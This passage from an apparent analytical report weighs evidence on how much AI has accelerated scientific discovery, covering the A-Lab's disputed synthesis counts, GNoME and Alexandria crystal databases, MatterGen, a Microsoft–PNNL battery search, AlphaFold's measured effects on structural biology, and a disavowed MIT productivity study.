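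Leeman and colleagues can keep their main conclusion, because the correction no longer claims that any of the compounds is new to science. Their warning also applies beyond the A-Lab. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt found the same problem in the compound Microsoft used to demonstrate MatterGen, its AI model for designing materials.

The two sides still differ on how many targets the A-Lab made, and much of the gap between 36 and three comes from what they count as made. The corrected article counts a target if the powder contains either the ordered crystal or a partly disordered version of it. The critics require evidence of the predicted order. Mg3NiO4 therefore counts only under the corrected article's standard, even if everyone agrees about where the atoms are.

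The better standard depends on why someone wants the material. Disorder can change how an oxide conducts electricity, responds to a magnet or speeds up a reaction. A battery company that chose a crystal for the calculated properties of its ordered form might find the disordered powder useless, but the powder is still informative for someone who only wants to know whether software can choose ingredients and temperatures.

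Definitions can't explain the disagreement about the poor fits. For a barium zirconium tin oxide, for example, Leeman and colleagues got a much better match with two unreacted ingredients and two known compounds than the A-Lab had with its target. The later reanalysis had the advantages of original data and outside review, and it concluded that a satisfactory fit for each of the 36 compounds required including the target. But the people who did it were defending their own result, and they acknowledge that many samples also contained large amounts of by-products. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of the field, now cites 36 out of 57 and accepts the A-Lab as evidence of automated synthesis, but defers to the correction on the claims of novelty.

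### How much time the A-Lab saved

The success rate depends on which count is used. The critics accept three compounds, but one of them was finished by hand, so they credit the 17 days of automatic operation with at most two.

| What counts | Compounds | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds made, original article | 41 | 2.4 |
| Compounds made, corrected article | 36 | 2.1 |
| Compounds made as predicted, Leeman and colleagues | 2 | 0.1 |
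| Compounds new to science, Leeman and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

The correction reduced the rate by only 12%. None of these rates measures a speedup, because nobody timed a team of chemists on the same targets.

Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. At the lab's 2023 rate of 21 experiments a day, a person would then finish one about every five days. Someone who heated one sample at a time might be that slow, but people can also put eight in a furnace together. A chemist who could make and scan four samples per working day would need about 18 weeks for the 353 experiments, which would make the A-Lab about seven times as fast.

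The 17 days were also unusually busy. Over a year and a half, the laboratory processed 2,455 samples, an average of 4.5 a day, according to Szymanski and colleagues. The fault rate averaged about 3.9% and fell over time. When a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

Working out what the A-Lab had made took much longer than making it. The correction appeared 782 days after the original article, 46 times as long as the experiment lasted. Much of that time presumably went on correspondence, peer review and waiting, so the delay overstates the work. The critics submitted their paper about nine weeks after the original article appeared. That is a better guide to how long a careful check takes, though seven people shared the work and probably had other things to do.

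Suppose that making the samples by hand would take 18 weeks and that checking them takes nine weeks in either case. The A-Lab would then cut the whole job from 27 weeks to about 11.4, making it 2.4 times as fast instead of 7. Leeman and colleagues go further, writing that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis and it is the slowest step.

The team could avoid some of this delay by checking only the most promising samples. But the A-Lab needs a quick answer for every sample, because a wrong answer can end the search for a recipe too early or send it in the wrong direction.

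### Later work at the A-Lab

The A-Lab's researchers have since changed how they identify powders. *Dara* (2025) describes software that searches for every combination of crystals that could plausibly explain a pattern. If several fit, it lists them all so that an expert or a further test can distinguish between them. This addresses one of the main criticisms, that the A-Lab looked for evidence of its target without properly considering known alternatives.

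In *The Precursor Genome*, Walters, McDermott and colleagues (2026) used this software in a much larger project. The A-Lab heated every possible pair of 46 common ingredients, 1,035 pairs in all, and recorded what happened, including the failures that published papers usually leave out. The software compared the patterns with crystals known from experiments and produced 1,950 refinements. Human experts checked and graded every one.

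The aim was to collect reliable data on how solids react, which could later save chemists time on recipes that don't work. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) already uses data on such reactions from the A-Lab to predict the temperature at which a mixture starts to react.

Automatic identification is still difficult elsewhere. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes a persistent bottleneck in handling peaks that don't match the expected crystal, and offers new software for this.

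Other projects have used the A-Lab to look for materials that conduct ions well, for possible use in batteries. In *Synthetic accessibility and sodium ion conductivity* (2025), the furnaces held their top temperature for 12 hours, compared with four in 2023. Longer heating can produce purer samples, but it slows each batch. *Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) describes a search for better conductors within another family of sodium compounds.

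The most ambitious of these projects uses a second version of the laboratory, inside a sealed box of nitrogen, for materials that air would damage. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 choose compositions for a family of lithium conductors, and they made and tested 352 samples. Of the first 75 samples that the AI proposed, one (1.33%) had both high purity and good conductivity, compared with four (5.33%) of the last 75. If those five samples had been split at random between the two groups, at least four would have landed in the later one about 18% of the time, so the improvement could easily be luck.

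The robots in this version take about 76 minutes to weigh, mix and grind each sample and prepare it for the X-ray scan, and people still seal each sample in plastic film by hand. Heating a batch takes 21 hours on average. With two furnaces that each hold six samples, the laboratory can heat at most about 14 a day, so the 352 samples needed nearly 26 days of heating even with both furnaces always full. A third furnace would shorten that time, but choosing compositions faster would not.

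## Databases of computed materials

The A-Lab took its targets from a database of crystals that existed only as calculations. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million more from its GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) project, and said they were equivalent to about 800 years of earlier discoveries. That is one of the largest time savings claimed for AI in science. The claim covers only one stage, predicting which crystals would be stable. Later checks suggest that most of GNoME's crystals would differ from the predictions if a chemist made them.

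### How software predicts a crystal

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME generates candidates. One method replaces some or all of the atoms of one element in a known crystal with atoms of a similar element, and it produced more than a billion candidates. Another starts with only a chemical formula, and a program tries 100 random arrangements of the atoms.

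Full quantum-mechanical calculations for a billion crystals would take far too long, so a neural network filters them first. It represents each crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours and estimates the total energy. Researchers then run density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for calculating a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics, on the most promising candidates and use the results to train a better network. DeepMind went through this cycle six times.

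A crystal is stable only if no other arrangement of its atoms has a lower energy. Take two elements, A and B, and set the energy of each pure element at zero. Suppose they form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, and someone proposes another, A3B. The same atoms could instead form a mixture of pure A and AB, with half the atoms in each, at an average of −200 meV per atom. If A3B has an energy of −150 meV per atom, it is unstable, because it would release energy by breaking down into that mixture. If its energy is −250 meV per atom, it counts as predicted stable.

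On a graph of energy against the proportion of B, the stable crystals lie at the corners of the convex hull, which has the shape of a string pulled tight beneath all the points. Each new stable crystal lowers part of the hull, which can leave older ones above it. If someone later finds A2B at −350 meV, the atoms of A3B could form a mixture of A and A2B at −262.5 meV, so A3B would no longer be stable.

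For this reason GNoME has two totals. The 2.2 million crystals lie below the hull as it stood before the project, but many of them compete with one another, and only 381,000 (17%) are on the updated hull. Adding these also removed at least 5,000 previously stable crystals from the hull.

Being on the hull is a useful but imperfect guide to whether a crystal can exist. Diamond, for example, is above the hull because carbon has a slightly lower energy as graphite. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only about half of the known crystals in the ICSD, the standard catalogue, are on the hull, and that 90% of the rest are within 67 meV per atom of it.

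### GNoME's speedup and the 800 years

GNoME clearly sped up the search for crystals on the hull. In the first round, fewer than 6% of the candidates that the network selected were stable according to DFT calculations. By the last round, more than 80% were. DeepMind therefore needed at least about 17 calculations for each stable crystal at the start and at most 1.25 at the end, at least a 13-fold reduction. This is a fairly good comparison because the same team used the same kind of calculation throughout. Some of the gain may have come from easier candidates, since later rounds included variations on crystals from earlier ones.

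There is also evidence that many of the calculations are right. When DeepMind repeated them with a more accurate version of DFT, 84% of the new crystals with two or three elements still came out as stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals by late 2023. That is only 0.2% of the 381,000, and nobody knows how many attempts to make the others have failed.

The figure of 800 years is based on the rate at which earlier computing projects found stable crystals. DeepMind's *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reports about 20,000 stable crystals known from experiments, and 48,000 when those projects' finds are included. The projects had therefore added 28,000 in about a decade. At that rate, finding 2.2 million crystals would take 786 years.

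*Google's DeepMind finds 2.2M crystal structures in materials science win* (Peel, 2023) describes the find as almost 800 years of "experimentally acquired knowledge". But the 28,000 crystals used as the baseline also came from computers, so the figure compares one computing project with earlier ones. It doesn't measure how long chemists would have needed to make the materials.

The division also mixes two definitions of stability. The earlier projects' 28,000 crystals were on the hull when DeepMind counted them, but most of the 2.2 million are not on the updated hull. Counting only the 381,000 that are on it gives 136 years. The earlier projects had also been speeding up, adding 13,000 of their crystals between 2021 and 2023, which shortens the equivalent time further.

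| GNoME crystals counted | Earlier rate of computed discovery | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 million below the old hull | 28,000 in a decade | 786 years |
| 381,000 on the updated hull | 28,000 in a decade | 136 years |
| 381,000 on the updated hull | 13,000 from 2021 to mid-2023 | 60–70 years |

Even the shortest of these is impressive for a project that started from 2021 copies of the databases and published its results in 2023. Google's computing power presumably explains some of this, since few academic groups could run as many calculations.

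### Alexandria

Alexandria, which researchers in Bochum and at several other universities maintain, is now comparable in size to GNoME. In December 2025 it held 5.8 million computed structures, 175,000 of them on its convex hull. Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* as the largest open database of stable materials.

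Alexandria now uses AI at every step before DFT. A generative model, trained on known and computed crystals, proposes new ones. A second model moves the atoms to lower-energy positions, and a third estimates the structure's distance from the convex hull. In the latest expansion, the researchers generated 119 million candidates and added 1.3 million structures after checking them with DFT, including 74,000 new stable crystals.

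The researchers report a 99% success rate, but they count any crystal within 100 meV per atom of the hull as a success. About 15% of the crystals they checked were on the hull itself, compared with 0.8% in a sample they produced by swapping elements without filtering by estimated stability. The new method therefore needs about one-twentieth as many DFT calculations to find each stable crystal. GNoME's 80% is the share of crystals that were stable relative to the old hull, and most of those later fell off the hull, so it isn't directly comparable with the 15%.

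Alexandria's main purpose is to supply data for other research. Its maintainers release all their structures, including the unstable ones, so anyone can train models on them. Other groups have searched it for superconductors, hard magnets and two-dimensional materials. Such a database can be valuable even if nobody makes most of the crystals in it.

### How many of the crystals are new and useful

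Cheetham and Seshadri, chemists with decades of experience making new compounds, examined GNoME's results in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They asked whether the predictions were credible, new and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three.

They read the first 250 entries in an online selection of about 2,000. Some were hard to believe, such as a fluoride with 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, which contained whole fluorine molecules. Others were impractical. The full list of 384,870 stable crystals includes 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute amounts. A tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, so about 11% of the crystals on the list contain highly radioactive elements.

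The most common problem was compositional disorder, in which similar elements share positions at random. This problem also undermined the A-Lab's claims. One predicted crystal puts terbium and samarium in separate positions, although their atoms have the same charge and almost the same size in the compound. In a real sample they would almost certainly mix, and the result would have the same structure as a compound that chemists described in 1960.

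Cheetham and Seshadri then picked ten crystals at random from the full list and found a known compound with a matching or closely related structure for each. The sample is small, but ten matches out of ten would occur less than 5% of the time if fewer than 74% of the entries had such a counterpart. Symmetry statistics for the whole list also suggest that many entries are variants of known compounds. Separating similar atoms makes a crystal less symmetrical, and the four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which cover about a third of it, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of known crystals.

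A crystal with a familiar structure can still be a useful discovery if its composition is new. Cheetham and Seshadri accept that GNoME proposes credible compositions, expect some of them to be truly new compounds, and welcome a longer list to explore. They had earlier found that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring known compounds. If that is right, a shortage of candidates seldom held the field back, and having ten times as many may speed up applications by much less than tenfold.

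Cheetham and Seshadri also object to calling the predictions "materials" before anyone has shown that they are useful. Merchant and colleagues list 528 promising lithium conductors, 25 times as many as an earlier study found. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that the proposed conductors contain elements such as tellurium or iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to react at the voltages inside a battery.

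### How much of GNoME would be disordered

Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a neural network to check 380,000 crystals, too many to check by hand. The network learned from about 71,000 known crystals which combinations of elements tend to mix. In tests on crystals outside its training data, it was right 90% of the time.

| Database | Share disordered |
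|---|---|
| Known crystals in the ICSD, after the researchers' selection | 35% (measured) |
| Materials Project, excluding crystals in the ICSD | 39–47% (predicted) |
| Alexandria, crystals on the hull | 37–43% (predicted) |
| GNoME | 80–84% (predicted) |

The lower figure in each range comes from a stricter setting, at which the network wrongly labelled fewer than 5% of ordered known crystals as disordered. If it worked as well on GNoME, the true share would be at least 79%, and probably higher, because the stricter setting also misses some disordered crystals. But GNoME's compositions are very different from those of known crystals, so Jakob and colleagues warn that the estimate is uncertain. The network's labels did match Cheetham and Seshadri's assessment of nine of their ten random examples. The network does not account for disorder caused by partly empty positions, so the total could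 be higher.

GNoME's crystals contain more elements than most, which gives similar elements more chances to mix. This doesn't fully explain the gap, because Cavignac and colleagues also found one among crystals with three elements, at 59–65% for GNoME and 35–39% for Alexandria. GNoME's way of proposing candidates probably contributed. About 61% of its stable crystals trace back to a step that replaced only some of an element's atoms with those of a similar element, and similar elements are the most likely to mix.

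Jakob and colleagues point out that a prediction is still somewhat useful when the compound turns out to be disordered, because the ordered version gives a rough idea of the compound's properties.

GNoME lists more stable crystals than Alexandria, but Cavignac and colleagues conclude that Alexandria already contains more new ordered crystals. About 100,000 to 110,000 of Alexandria's 175,000 stable crystals should be ordered, compared with 61,000 to 76,000 of GNoME's 381,000. But Jakob and colleagues analysed a later GNoME release with 554,054 crystals on or very near the hull, of which 89,000 to 111,000 should be ordered. By that estimate, the two databases contain about the same number of ordered crystals.

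### Predicting which crystals chemists can make

Trying to make each of GNoME's 381,000 crystals once would take about 50 years at the A-Lab's fastest pace of 21 samples a day. Nobody needs to make them all, but choosing the right few hundred requires a reliable way to tell which ones a laboratory can make. Several groups have trained models for this, but they all face the problem that published papers report successful syntheses and hardly any failures.

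Schlesinger and colleagues tested four of these models on 2,673 hypothetical oxides from a generative model. Nobody had tried to make the oxides, so the researchers judged the models' answers against each oxide's calculated distance from the hull and a calculated score for how strongly the best available ingredients would tend to form the target instead of by-products. A lower score is better.

Two known oxides show why the second quantity matters. LaNb3O9 and LaGaO3 are almost equally far above the hull, at 31 and 33 meV per atom. But the usual ingredients of LaNb3O9 tend much more strongly to form another compound, LaNbO4, so its score is 102 meV per atom, compared with 40 for LaGaO3.

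The researchers found that 92% of 2,495 successful recipes in the literature had a score below 100 meV. They counted a material as a plausible target if its score and its distance from the hull were both below 100 meV. Only 16% of the invented oxides met both criteria, but three of the four models rated 50%, 72% and 77% of all the invented oxides as makeable. Those three models also gave that rating to 39% to 66% of the oxides more than 200 meV above the hull, which chemists could almost never make.

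The fourth model selected 14%, close to the researchers' figure, but it included only 40% of the oxides that passed both tests. The limits are also only rules of thumb. Chemists have made LaNb3O9 even though its score is just over 100. An oxide that passes both tests may still be impossible to make, so only experiments can show how good the models are.

Schlesinger and colleagues call synthesis the main bottleneck in discovering materials. They estimate that calculating the two quantities for one material takes hours with DFT or minutes with a machine-learning substitute, while an experiment takes days. Faster calculation would therefore save little time unless it also led to fewer failed experiments.

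### MatterGen's showcase compound

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals to match properties specified by the user, rather than searching a database for them. In January 2025 Microsoft's researchers reported that they had used the model to design TaCr2O6, a very hard compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and had made the compound in the laboratory. They acknowledged that their sample was disordered, with tantalum and chromium sharing positions.

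Juelsholt argues that the compound was not new. Chemists had reported a disordered oxide with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium in 1971 and worked out its structure by 1972. Microsoft's sample has the same structure. The 1972 structure was in the reference set that Microsoft used to check whether predictions were new, and three ordered versions of it were in MatterGen's training data. The check apparently missed the match because the predicted crystal was ordered and the known one was not.

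If Microsoft had made TaCr2O6 as intended, its product would still differ in composition from the known compound, with tantalum making up 33% of the metal atoms rather than 50%. Juelsholt reanalysed the published X-ray pattern and estimated that tantalum made up 43%. Microsoft's analysis had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and can distort the estimated composition. Juelsholt's estimate is also uncertain, because Microsoft had not described the X-ray instrument in enough detail to correct for its effects.

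A new composition could be useful if it performed better than the known ones, but this one did slightly worse on bulk modulus, or resistance to compression. Microsoft measured 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for a material from the 1970s that contains equal amounts of the same two metals.

One compound is limited evidence for judging a model that can generate thousands. Juelsholt looked for other known compounds among MatterGen's published predictions and found only a group of iron-based oxides, which Microsoft's researchers had already described as probable ordered versions of disordered crystals. They had also published their data and code, which made the reanalysis possible. But TaCr2O6 was the compound they chose to synthesise, and it took a specialist to recognise it as a known compound. If every promising prediction needs a specialist to check it, specialists' time will limit how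 many a laboratory can use.

### From 32 million candidates to one battery

A project by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State shows how time was split between computing and laboratory work. The project sought a solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries ions between the electrodes. Solid electrolytes could make batteries safer by replacing the flammable liquids used today. Microsoft's *Discoveries in weeks, not years* describes how the search narrowed.

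| Step | Candidates left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposes combinations of elements | 32 million | |
| AI selects stable crystals | About 500,000 | |
| AI filters by reactivity and ability to conduct | 800 | |
| DFT and simulations of moving atoms | 150 | |
| Filters for cost and availability | 23, five of them already known | 80 hours for all the computing |
| PNNL's scientists review the list | About 6 | |
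| PNNL makes one compound and builds a working battery | 1 | Under nine months, including the review |
| Long-term testing and scale-up | – | Still to come in January 2024 |

Microsoft published the results of the first screening, which cut 32 million candidates to 500,000, in August 2023, according to its *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024). PNNL (2024) announced the working battery on 9 January 2024 and said it had taken under nine months from the day its scientists received the candidates. The computing took a little over three days, or about 1% of the time from the first candidate to the battery if PNNL's work took the full nine months.

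It is hard to say how much time the 80 hours replaced. Microsoft says the AI models ran up to half a million times faster than the quantum calculations they stood in for, but without AI nobody would have screened 32 million crystals. Chemists would have started with a few known families of electrolytes and tried to improve them, which might have taken months or years and might have led to a different material. The compound chosen from this wide search contains both lithium and sodium ions, which researchers had assumed would not move well through the same solid. In PNNL's tests, the two seemed to help each other move. The sodium could cut the amount of lithium by as much as 70%.

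PNNL calls nine months "a blink of an eye" compared with traditional methods but doesn't say how long those methods take. Much of the work was manual. A chemist ground the ingredients with a mortar and pestle, pressed them into a pellet, heated it in a vacuum tube and ground it up again for analysis. This took ten hours or more, which is quick compared with the one or two weeks some materials need. The first battery also fell short of the best published electrolytes, so the team still had to improve the compound.

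When Berkeley Lab announced GNoME's contribution to the Materials Project, the project's founder, Kristin Persson, said that a material must still have the right properties, work inside a device, and be possible to produce in large amounts at an acceptable cost. For the battery, this meant testing hundreds of cells over thousands of charging cycles, then repeating the tests with other shapes and sizes. If a cycle takes two hours, 10,000 cycles take more than two years, even if the laboratory tests many cells at once.

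Vijay Murugesan, who leads the materials group at PNNL, hopes for software that could predict a battery's performance after 10,000 cycles and five years of use. Such software could save far more time than a faster search for candidates. But its developers would need data from batteries that had already been used for years, and a new electrolyte might wear out in ways that older ones did not.

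## Statistical studies of whole fields and research organisations

Rentosertib, the A-Lab and PNNL's battery are well known because each produced something worth announcing. Economists who study science can avoid this kind of selection by counting the output of thousands of laboratories, including those where AI made no difference. But scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already have been more productive, so estimates of AI's effect depend heavily on the comparison group.

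### AlphaFold and experimental structures

AlphaFold offers the best opportunity so far to study AI's effect on a whole field statistically, because it came as a surprise and does one well-defined job. In a 2020 competition, AlphaFold2 predicted protein structures almost as accurately as experiments can measure them. Google DeepMind released 365,000 predictions for free in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Before that, determining a protein's structure by experiment often took months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Scientists had solved about 130,000 different structures in five decades.

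Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, counted the structures that laboratories added to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures, from 2017 to early 2024. The rate hardly changed after AlphaFold2's release, even though predicted structures had become easier to get. More than 60% of the structures from the end of that period came from data collected after the release, so laboratories weren't just finishing old projects.

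The way scientists solved protein structures did change. In X-ray crystallography, they reconstruct a protein from the pattern of X-rays it scatters, which is much easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Previously, that starting structure had to come from an earlier experiment. By early 2024, when scientists used this method on a protein with no experimentally solved relative, they started from an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

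Hill and Stein's archive data don't show how much time this saved. A later version of their paper includes a survey, which is described in *What Was AlphaFold?*, a blog post by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project that is critical of the AI industry. According to the post, researchers now spend 40% of their time on structure determination, down from 47%. If they solve as many structures as before, that stage is now about 1.2 times as fast. Only 6% of the structural biologists surveyed usually or always trust predictions enough to skip experiments.

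Comparing users with non-users gives a larger effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers whose work built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. They matched researchers with similar earlier careers, but acknowledge that productive scientists may have been quicker to adopt the tool. They also measured use by citations, which overstates how much people rely on the tool day to day. Google DeepMind supported the study but did not control its methods. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) describes the result as an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures, but the 45% to 49% figure covers all submissions.

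Even if AlphaFold caused the whole difference, its effect would be hard to see in the total number of structures deposited. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came from papers citing AlphaFold2. If the laboratories behind those papers would have deposited a third fewer structures without AlphaFold, the field's output rose by only about 7%.

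### New proteins or familiar ones

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins instead of people. AlphaFold2 confidently predicts the whole structure of some proteins and only part of others. After its release, laboratories deposited 41% more structures of the fully predicted proteins, relative to proteins with no usable prediction. This is consistent with the flat total, because a laboratory that drops a poorly predicted protein to work on a well-predicted one widens the gap between the two groups without doing more experiments.

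The growth came from proteins with known structures, for which further structures rose by 64%. Many of these showed the protein in a different shape or attached to another molecule, details that AlphaFold2's predictions usually leave out. First structures did not become more common, and a larger share of them were of proteins closely related to ones with known structures.

Sun and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from the same archive. The share of laboratories' targets that were new had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the old trend had continued. Sun and colleagues disagree with Mohnen and Gans partly because they use a different baseline and count the end of a decline as a gain. But they also found that the change was concentrated among proteins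 that AlphaFold2 predicts well, which is hard to reconcile with Mohnen and Gans's result. It is still unsettled whether AlphaFold has drawn experimenters towards unfamiliar proteins.

The evidence is clearer for biologists who use structures but don't solve them. Only about 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a carefully curated database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. A prediction added little for those proteins but gave the first detailed picture of the rest, so Hill and Stein could use the solved proteins as a comparison group. After AlphaFold2's release, the number of papers on unsolved proteins, excluding those that reported structures, rose by 16% to 25% relative to the number on solved ones. By 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%.

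One such paper concerned how sperm and egg cells fuse. AlphaFold's structure of Tmem81, a protein with no previously known role in reproduction, helped a team work out that three sperm proteins act together to recognise the egg. The team then confirmed this with experiments.

Some of the increase may have come from scientists switching from solved proteins to unsolved ones. Each solved protein had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers as each unsolved one, but there were far fewer solved proteins, so each group accounted for roughly half of the literature. Even if the extra papers displaced no others, the total would have grown by only about a tenth. That is a real benefit from a single tool, but much smaller than one might expect from MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison of AlphaFold with millions of researcher-years of experiments.

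| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Before and after July 2021 | Experimental structures | Almost none |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | AlphaFold2 users and other structural biologists | Experimental structures | 45–49% more |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | AlphaFold2 users and other structural biologists | Papers | 2.5% more |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with full and with no usable predictions | Experimental structures | 41% more |
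| Hill and Stein | Previously unsolved and solved proteins | Papers not reporting a structure | 16–25% more |
| Hill and Stein | Previously unsolved and solved proteins | Tests of small molecules on the protein | No significant change |

### Why drug discovery has hardly moved

The last row of the table is the most relevant to medicine. It comes from ChEMBL, a public database of published tests of whether small molecules bind to a target. Hill and Stein found no shift in these tests towards newly predicted proteins by 2024. But the estimate is imprecise and drug companies often keep such tests private, so there could still have been a modest increase.

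Other measures of practical use are mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold2 were about twice as likely as other structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles. But researchers who used AlphaFold2 saw no significant increase in clinical citations across all their work. Patents were 23% to 34% more likely to cite AlphaFold2-linked work, but other recent advances in structural biology had a similar effect.

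A likely explanation is that the lack of a protein structure rarely held up drug projects. Companies first have to validate the target, which takes experiments on cells and animals. A structure can suggest what a protein does, but it doesn't show that the protein causes a disease. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, yet approved drugs target only about 15% of these.

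Much work can remain after the structure of a drug's target is known, as with the HIV drug saquinavir. Researchers already knew that HIV needs an enzyme called HIV-1 protease to multiply when its structure was published in 1989. Chemists used the structure to design molecules that fit the enzyme, and regulators sped up their reviews because of the AIDS epidemic, but saquinavir was not approved until 1995.

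According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project's account of the later paper, discovering a link between a gene and a disease has raised patent applications by more than 100% within four to five years, compared with a rise of 5% to 10% since 2025 for proteins whose structures AlphaFold revealed. This suggests that companies were waiting much more for evidence about disease than for structures.

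Berkeley Lab reports that about 10% of AlphaFold2's highest-confidence predictions contain errors too large for drug design, and that its predictions leave out other molecules bound to the protein. The omission is less of a problem with newer tools such as DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules.

AlphaFold may still lead to drug projects. Drug Discovery News' *AlphaFold in drug discovery* says the biggest practical benefit is access to structures for targets that never had one, mainly for early research. Hill and Stein found that papers on how proteins with previously unsolved structures relate to disease had increased sharply by 2024. If those papers identify good targets, AlphaFold will have contributed to drugs that don't yet appear in the data.

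### The disavowed study of a materials laboratory

For a few months, one paper seemed to provide the evidence that was missing for materials. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described a large American company that had given its scientists a machine-learning tool for generating new materials. According to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted*, he claimed to have tracked about a thousand materials scientists before and after the tool was introduced.

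Teams with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. With trustworthy data, the study would have been very valuable, because it followed many projects inside one company, had a comparison group and counted products as well as discoveries.

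The paper spread quickly. Futurism reports that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service also referred to it. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it.

Acemoglu and Autor later developed doubts about the paper and took them to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. MIT declined to publish the outcome of its review, citing student privacy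 law.

The 44%, 39% and 17% figures should therefore not count as evidence for or against AI. Nor do they support the idea that the gain shrinks between discovery and product, although one would expect that if the later stages stayed slow.

Anyone who used the paper to estimate AI's effect on industrial research needs another source, but there is no comparable study of materials companies. GNoME and Alexandria measured how efficiently software finds stable crystals, and studies of self-driving laboratories have measured how many experiments an algorithm saves on one task. Neither shows how much AI increases the number of discoveries a company's researchers make or the number of products that reach customers.

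### AI use and the number of papers

The largest studies cover publications across many fields. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

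The first figure compares AI users with non-users, who may differ in other ways, so it should not be read as a threefold speedup. Suppose that scientists in well-funded groups publish six papers a year, those in other groups publish two, and AI has no effect. If 80% of AI users but only 20% of non-users work in well-funded groups, users will average 5.2 papers and non-users 2.8, which is 1.9 times as many. The AlphaFold research suggests that such differences matter a great deal. When Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched scientists by their earlier careers, AlphaFold2 users published only 2.5% more papers than non-users. Other AI tools may have larger effects, but 2.5% is far below the 200% increase that a threefold speedup would mean.

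Even a real increase in papers doesn't necessarily mean faster discovery. A group can split one result across several papers or use AI to write up minor findings it would once have left unpublished, and many groups can publish slightly different analyses of the same data. Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted work moves towards the areas with the most data and attracts less follow-on research, so science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. They conclude that AI seems to automate established fields more than it opens new ones.

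*When AI Meets Science* (2026), which draws on more than 227 million academic works, similarly finds that AI-based research is more concentrated in a few topics than other research. It receives more citations, but journals are also more likely to retract it, except in computer science and some other physical sciences and engineering fields. The citations may partly reflect how fashionable AI is, and a retracted paper can waste the time of scientists who have built on it.

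Averages and counts can also hide progress when scientists use AI to take on harder problems. Structures from papers citing AlphaFold2 fit their experimental data less well on average, but Sun and colleagues found that the difference disappeared when they compared structures with equally sharp data. The AlphaFold2 projects had started with poorer data, probably because scientists were using the tool on harder proteins. Similarly, a laboratory that used AI to solve one very difficult protein instead of three easy ones would appear a third as productive in a count of structures.

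### How long the evidence takes to arrive

Unlike case histories, field-wide data include the projects on which a tool didn't help, and they can show whether growth in one area came at the expense of another. Hill and Stein found, for example, that binding tests in drug discovery had not increased, a result nobody would have announced in a press release. A tenfold rise in output would be obvious even in noisy data, but an effect of 10% or 20% is much harder to separate from the effects of funding changes, the pandemic or other new tools.

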